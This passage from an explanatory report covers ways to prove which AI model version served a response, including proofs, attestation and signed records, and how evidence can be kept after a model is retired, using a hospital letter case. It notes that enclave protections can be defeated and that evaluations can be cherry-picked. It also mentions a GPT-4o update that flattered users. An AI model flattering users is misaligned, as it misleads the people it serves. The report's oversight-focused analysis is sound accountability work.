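| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU |
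| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active for each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one GPU, in batches |

Anthropic released FlashProve, the largest of these, in November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The tests used Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model.

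Generating these proofs is practical for an evaluation. If the notes and letter for each of the hospital's 200 visits fit into 1,024 tokens, one GPU could generate proofs for the whole trial in about half an hour, and checking them would take about an hour. Proving every request to a popular service is less practical because the provider would need dozens of times as many GPUs.

### What the 2026 proofs leave out

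Solberg describes several limits of FlashProve. By default, a proof covers only one token, the model's most probable next word after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random choice of words that most products use, and a reply cut short still passes as a complete one. Sable covers both random choice and the rule for stopping, but its proofs leak enough information about the weights to reveal them after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only open models.

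Sable and FlashProve also prove the computation of a modified model. A proof needs exact arithmetic, which ordinary inference doesn't use, so both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most probable word as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within two points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, but Solberg gives no figures for refusals.

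For an approval, the evaluators therefore have to test the whole-number version, and the provider has to serve it. Attaching a proof about that version to a system card for the original would create a mismatch like the one between o3-preview and the released o3, though probably a smaller one.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving replies from a service's existing software, with ordinary precision and random word choice. The design also covers hidden prompts and how much a model reasons. It is at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that the proofs keep the weights secret is partly unfinished.

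Another option needs less computation and suits an auditor who already has the weights. *From Models to Services* describes TOPLOC, in which the provider stores compact codes computed from the model's intermediate results. The auditor recomputes the codes and can detect a different model, prompt or precision while ignoring harmless rounding differences. An assessor working inside a company could do this, but the hospital couldn't because it doesn't have the weights.

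### Prompts, filters and routing

The hospital approved more than a set of weights. The two methods cover the rest of its system differently.

| | Remote attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the customer trusts | The chip maker, and the security of the machine | The mathematics and the checking program |
| Extra cost | About 3% to 15% in one H100 test | 41 to 94 times the computation in 2026 systems |
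| System prompt | Covered if the enclave signs a hash of it | Covered as part of the input |
| Filters | Covered if they run inside an enclave | Outside the proof in Sable and FlashProve |
| Routing | Each server needs its own report | The proof belongs to the reply, whichever server wrote it |
| Readiness | On sale from large cloud companies | Prototypes and one new commercial product |

Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected boundary. If the provider's filter runs on an ordinary machine in front of the enclave, its replacement in August would not change any hash in the attestation report. The vendor's application also runs outside the boundary, so it could shorten a letter after the enclave had signed it. The hospital would notice only if it also received the signed original.

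Several designs extend these proofs to more of the system. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) signs one hash over the system prompt, the inputs, the model and the output, so the July edit would show up in every letter's record. *KNOX* (2026), designed for AI agents, adds a signed record that every applicable safeguard approved an action before it ran. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) runs the gateway that forwards requests inside an enclave and records where each request went, including any switch to a backup, but its live demonstration used only one route. A vendor could in principle combine all three, but each new component adds software that someone has to inspect.

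The methods also differ in whether they detect faults. Attestation identifies the program that ran but does not check whether it works correctly. If Anthropic had used attestation in August 2025, the report for the new word-selection code would have been valid despite the bug. A proof that covers word selection, as Sable's does, would have failed whenever the bug dropped the right word.

Attestation works even when a system's word choice is random. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that a signature can tie a particular output to a particular system even if nobody could reproduce that output. The signature doesn't show that the system would give the same answer again.

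### What customers can buy

Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud both sell protected machines on which a vendor can run its own open model. Microsoft also offers Azure Confidential AI Inferencing, which runs the model for the customer inside an enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the service's public policy, which lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. That list would cover much of the hospital's manifest. The paper also mentions that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference, which is not a product that customers can buy.

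Zero-knowledge proofs are newer to the market. The start-up Attestable launched a commercial version in August 2026, according to noze. Attestable limits requests to 16,000 tokens, uses whole numbers for part of the calculation and labels its speed measurements as alpha results. Anthropic has released FlashProve's code but not a service. Constantin (2026) reports it as "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

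It is unclear whether any commercial service ties its attestation to a published evaluation. A list of approved versions provides that link only if an evaluator has published results for the same hashes. A developer could create the link by adding the hash of the tested weights to its system card, a small step compared with the engineering already done. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, proving which version is running looks feasible with current methods. Its example is an auditor who wants to know whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated.

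The hospital doesn't have to wait for this if an open model writes good enough letters. Its vendor could rent a protected machine, put the model, prompt, filter and letter templates on it, and run the trial there. The evaluation and later letters would then carry the same hashes. But the vendor would have to maintain the whole system itself, and each security update would change the hash of the serving software.

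### Where the guarantees stop

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip maker's keys and the hardware that protects them. Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated the protection of current chips using cheap equipment, so a signature is weaker evidence when the machine's owner has a reason to cheat. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral company host the enclaves that run audits. When a chip maker withdraws its certificate for a faulty firmware version, evaluations signed under that version no longer count as verified, and the auditor has to run them again.

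Zero-knowledge proofs avoid these problems but depend on complicated software. FlashProve's developers proved the protocol secure in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. According to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare the three. The developers also supply a slower proof checker written in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast checker on every test proof.

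A developer can also misuse valid evidence by running ten evaluations in an enclave and publishing only the best result. Every signature would still be genuine. Imamura proposes that customers specify in advance which tests they require and with what settings. A public log of every evaluation started, including unfinished ones, would also help.

Even complete evidence of which version is running doesn't show that the version is safe, which has to be judged from the tests. If the hospital's system still matched c45e206b in September, the committee could still apply the March results to it, but those results would be only as good as the trial that produced them. The April 2025 GPT-4o update would still have flattered users even if OpenAI had run all its tests of the update in an enclave and published a valid signature for each result.

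## When the tested version has been retired

In March of the following year, the model provider shuts down the snapshot that the hospital tested. In May, a patient complains about a letter from April of the year before. The letter left out her penicillin allergy, her family doctor prescribed penicillin, and she had a severe reaction. The hospital has complete records, including the visit notes, the draft, the signed letter and the approval of manifest c45e206b. The dates show that the tested snapshot wrote the draft, since the alias didn't move until that June. But the investigators can't run that snapshot again, and neither can anyone else outside the provider.

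The shutdown doesn't undo the approval. Anyone can still read the evidence the committee had and judge whether its decision was reasonable. The investigators have lost only the chance to test the model further, but some complaints depend on new tests.

### Records that outlast the model

The EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to keep certain documents for ten years after putting the system on the market or into service. They include the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. A separate article requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. As Ku and Siddiqui point out in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), neither article requires anyone to keep the model available to run.

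Providers usually retire models long before the ten years are over. Siddiqui collected the dates of 22 retirements at three providers, and Ku recalculated the results. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months (range 3.9 to 40.3), and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The census isn't complete, and two of its dates were planned shutdowns that Google later moved by four days, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. If a company launched a high-risk system on the day its model came out, and the model lasted the median time, the company would have to keep the documents for eight and a half years after the shutdown.

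The six-month minimum for logs can cause the opposite problem. A provider could delete the log of a decision while the model that made it is still running. Investigators could then test the model but would have no record of the input that led to the decision.

Researchers have already lost access to models in this way. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a fairness audit, repeated after 13 months, of whether models favour founders with an elite education when assessing venture pitches. Of the four original models, two had been retired, one was no longer available through the route the researchers had used, and the fourth had a shutdown date. The bias appeared in all 16 runs across five providers, so the general finding still held. Results from other models cannot support an approval in the same way, because an approval concerns one version.

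*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in a study became unavailable in two waves, in June and July 2026. The study's records couldn't show whether some earlier failures came from the model, the provider, a time limit or the researchers' own test software. By the time the researchers investigated these failures, they could no longer run the models involved.

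### One model, several shutdown dates

A model retired from one service may still be running on another. Abraham and Bucknall note that Claude 3 Haiku, for example, remained on Amazon Bedrock for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. The table adds dates from Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which also lists later shutdowns for some regions.

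| Service | Scheduled shutdown of Claude 3 Haiku | Days after Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | 20 April 2026 | 0 |
| Google Cloud | 23 August 2026 | 125 |
| Amazon Bedrock, most regions | 10 September 2026 | 143 |
| Amazon Bedrock in Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo | 13 November 2026 | 207 |
| Amazon Bedrock in Canada | 27 November 2026 | 221 |

Abraham and Bucknall found that one version of Cohere's Command R was due to stay on Bedrock for 338 days after Cohere retired it. A company can also retire the same model from its own products on different dates. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it on the API, where its last snapshots are due to shut down 11 months later. An approval record should therefore name the service as well as the snapshot.

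These extra months are of limited use to investigators. AWS doesn't let new customers use a model scheduled for shutdown, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. Google Cloud also limited Claude 3 Haiku to existing customers. An investigator who opens an account after a complaint arrives is probably too late, unless the provider agrees to a private arrangement. The other service may also have its own filter, so a test there would show how the model behaves but not how the approved system behaved.

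### How much warning customers get

The main providers publish minimum notice periods for retiring models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, and OpenAI promises six months for most of its models.

| Service | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, shutdown on 22 January 2027 |
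| OpenAI's API | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, for models launched before 7 September 2026 | Six months | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice period from 8 October 2026, shutdown on 8 April 2027 |

Providers sometimes give less notice than they commit to. OpenAI allows exceptions for safety or compliance, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without citing either reason. In the Bedrock regions where Claude 3 Haiku lasted longest, AWS lists a notice period of only about four to six weeks. *Auditing a Moving Target* could check two cases, and the providers had not kept to their notice periods in either.

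In Abraham and Bucknall's worked example, the auditor's one remaining option was to repeat some of the published tests on gpt-5-2025-08-07. GPT-5's shutdown will also remove that option, because the snapshot won't be available through the standard API after 11 December 2026. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for continued access, which a large company might consider but an academic auditor probably couldn't afford.

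The hospital may not hear about a shutdown, because Anthropic emails customers who are actively using the model on its API, and here that customer would be the vendor. The hospital's contract should require the vendor to pass the notice on promptly, as the GSA clause does for federal agencies.

### What investigators can still find out

Ku and Siddiqui distinguish kinds of claim that someone might want to check after a model has been retired. The main ones, as they apply to the penicillin complaint, are as follows.

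| Question | In the penicillin case | What the investigators need |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The draft left out the allergy, and a doctor signed it | The dated draft and signed letter, with hashes or signatures to show that nobody has altered them |
| On what basis? | The notes mentioned the allergy, and the committee had approved this version on condition that a doctor read every letter | The notes, prompt, settings and manifest, with the evaluation and approval records |
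| What if the input had been different? | Would the draft have included the allergy if the notes had listed it first? | The old model, or saved results from a test of the same change |

Good records are enough to establish what happened. To establish whether the basis for approval still held, investigators also need to know how people used the draft. Ojewale and colleagues recommend linking a model's outputs to the decisions that followed, so that reviewers can judge how heavily people relied on them. If the log shows that the doctor signed 30 letters in five minutes, the condition that a doctor reads every letter was not met.

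A model's own explanation is weaker evidence of why it made a decision. Siddiqui ran two Llama models on 50 cases each, three times per case, and asked for a decision and a reason. In 38 of the 100 combinations of model and case, the decision stayed the same but the wording of the reason changed. Some changes may have been trivial, since the comparison required an exact match. Still, a saved explanation is only a record of what the model wrote, not proof of what caused the decision.

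Nobody can work out from records how a retired language model would have replied to a new input, because the model computes each reply from its whole input using billions of weights. Finding out requires running the model with the same weights. Training it again from its documentation wouldn't help either, because the same training process can produce models that behave differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) concludes that, of the four kinds of access it considers, only access to the trained model avoids this problem.

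What-if questions matter most to people who believe a decision was unfair. Suppose a job applicant suspects that a ranking tool marked her down for a career break. The most direct test is to submit the same application without the break and see whether her rank changes. The tester also has to run the original application many times to see how much the rank varies when nothing in the application changes. Ku and Siddiqui calculate that even after 30 identical results, a system could still give a different result about 11% of the time.

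They summarise the conditions for checking a claim later in a formula, which in plain words is:

can check the claim = record is intact AND (record is enough OR saved tests cover it OR (model still runs AND test was planned in advance))

If none of the conditions in the outer brackets holds, Ku and Siddiqui want the reviewer to state that the question can't be answered, rather than run the test on a newer model without disclosing the substitution.

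### Testing the replacement instead

The newer model is a tempting substitute because the provider usually recommends it. Ku and Siddiqui examined one such recommendation. Groq, a company that hosts open models, advises customers of its Llama 3.3 70B service to move to GPT-OSS 120B. Siddiqui had already run both models three times on each of the same 50 approve-or-decline cases, so Ku could compare the models' most common decisions case by case.

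The two models disagreed on 19 of the 50 cases, or 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 52%. Llama approved 23 cases and GPT-OSS approved six. GPT-OSS refused 18 of the cases that Llama approved, and approved one that Llama refused. Random variation explains little of this disagreement, because across all four models in the experiment, repeated runs produced different decisions for only four of the 200 combinations of model and case.

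Ku and Siddiqui disclose several weaknesses in the comparison. They chose it after Siddiqui had collected the data. The models also ran with different settings, which may have caused some of the reversals. Llama could write at most 120 tokens, while GPT-OSS could write 900 and had its reasoning effort set to low. Fifty cases are also too few to show how often replacements disagree in general. Another of Groq's recommended moves, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-OSS 20B, reversed the decision in 64% of cases, but that figure is even less informative. The old model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so almost any stricter model would have reversed many of its decisions.

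The result still shows that a recommended replacement can produce different decisions in many cases. If the hospital's new snapshot includes the allergy when it redrafts the letter, that doesn't show what the old one would have done with clearer notes. It also doesn't show that the old snapshot was unusually error-prone, since the new one might fail on other letters.

Investigators wouldn't need a substitute for Llama 3.3 70B. Its weights are public, so they could run it themselves, and AWS plans to offer it on Bedrock until 30 March 2027.

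### What to save before a shutdown

A customer of a closed model has to collect evidence while the model is still running. Ku and Siddiqui propose a *preservation package* for important decisions, which contains:

- the decision, with the input, instructions, rules and evidence behind it
- the model's identifier, the service that ran it and its settings
- hashes and signatures, so that an outsider can check that nobody has changed the files
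- repeated runs of unchanged cases, to show how much the output varies
- what-if tests planned in advance, with every raw reply
- who can still run the model, and until when
- a list of questions that nobody tested and that will have no answer once the model is gone

The package counts as independently verified only if a verifier outside the company's control has signed it. A claim of independence in the file isn't enough. Ku and Siddiqui have drafted a machine-readable format but don't report that any organisation uses it. Producing the full package for every letter the hospital sends would be excessive. The what-if tests and the list of untested questions are the most useful additions, because ordinary record-keeping rarely includes them.

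The hospital could have prepared these tests with its 25 invented patients. For each patient, the vendor would write four altered versions of the notes, for example with the allergy at the end instead of the beginning, or with the patient's sex changed. The system would then produce 20 drafts from each original and each altered version, or 2,500 in total. Software can generate them overnight, and nobody has to read them unless a complaint arrives. In the penicillin case, investigators could then have looked up how often the old snapshot left out an allergy that came late in the notes.

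The vendor should run such tests when the committee approves the system, before any part of it changes. The main weakness is that the hospital has to guess what people will later complain about. If the cause of a complaint was an unusual abbreviation in the notes, the saved drafts wouldn't reveal it.

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes a similar policy for building a collection of machine-written text. The project samples closed models while they are still available, but generally not open models that can be archived in full. It missed the original GPT-3, which the paper describes as "probably lost forever".

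### Keeping the weights

Answering questions that nobody anticipated requires a runnable copy of the retired version. If the model is open, the vendor can keep one itself. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) warns that open weights make a stable version possible but don't guarantee it, since the developer may update or withdraw them. The vendor should therefore store the weights along with the serving software and a note of the precision and hardware. Some hosts also keep old versions running. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate's customers could still call earlier versions by their content hash.

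Outsiders depend on the developer when a model is closed. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and keeps the transcripts, though these are unlikely to help anyone investigating a particular letter.

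Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat website and to API customers who ask for it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (February 2026). The company doesn't promise the same for other models, though it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

The commitment is valuable because it keeps later tests possible, but it doesn't entitle the hospital to a test. It also covers only the weights, so without the old filter, serving software and settings, Anthropic could reproduce the model's behaviour but not necessarily the service that customers used. The commitment would also end if the company failed, which is when customers may most need someone to keep the files.

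*Escrow* would address that last problem. A developer deposits a copy with an independent body, which may use it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order or the developer's bankruptcy. Software buyers have long made similar arrangements for source code, and Siddiqui has proposed them for AI models whose decisions people may later dispute. In the hospital's case, the deposit would need to include everything in manifest c45e206b, and the escrow body would need staff who could still get it running years later.

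### When a runnable copy is worth the cost

At about two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical cloud price, a two-terabyte model costs roughly $500 a year to store. Serving it to the public is much more expensive. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of public access rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. This is a good reason to retire models from public use, but a much weaker reason to refuse an occasional test for an investigation. Such a test might need a few machines for an afternoon, and the engineers' time to restore old software would probably cost more than the machines.

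Security is a stronger argument against escrow. Escrow gives thieves a second place to steal the weights, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its filters. Having the developer keep the only copy, in storage it already protects, adds much less risk. The developer could then run tests on request and use remote attestation to show that the weights match the approved hash. The applicant or patient would get the results without anyone releasing the model.

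Preserving the inputs also creates a confidentiality risk. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes a copyright case in which a court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Logs kept for one dispute can contain the private conversations of people uninvolved in it. The hospital can reduce this risk by leaving visit notes in the patient record, where it has to keep them anyway, and storing only their hashes with the approval. It still needs the notes themselves for a rerun, because nobody can recover them from a hash.

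Whether all this is worthwhile depends on what the investigation is for. In the penicillin case, the records show that the notes mentioned the allergy, the draft omitted it and the doctor missed the omission. That is probably enough to answer the patient and to change how doctors check letters. To protect future patients, the hospital should look for the same weakness in its current model, which it can do without the old one.

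The rejected job applicant has more to lose from a shutdown, because testing the current model wouldn't show how the old one treated her. Developers and vendors should therefore prioritise keeping runnable versions of systems that make or strongly influence hiring, lending, marking and other decisions about individuals, for as long as people can challenge those decisions. For a university, that may be only a few months after the exams, and it can often avoid the problem by choosing a snapshot that will be available until after its appeals deadline. For example, Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, and Claude Opus 5.5 will stay on its API until at least 22 September 2027.
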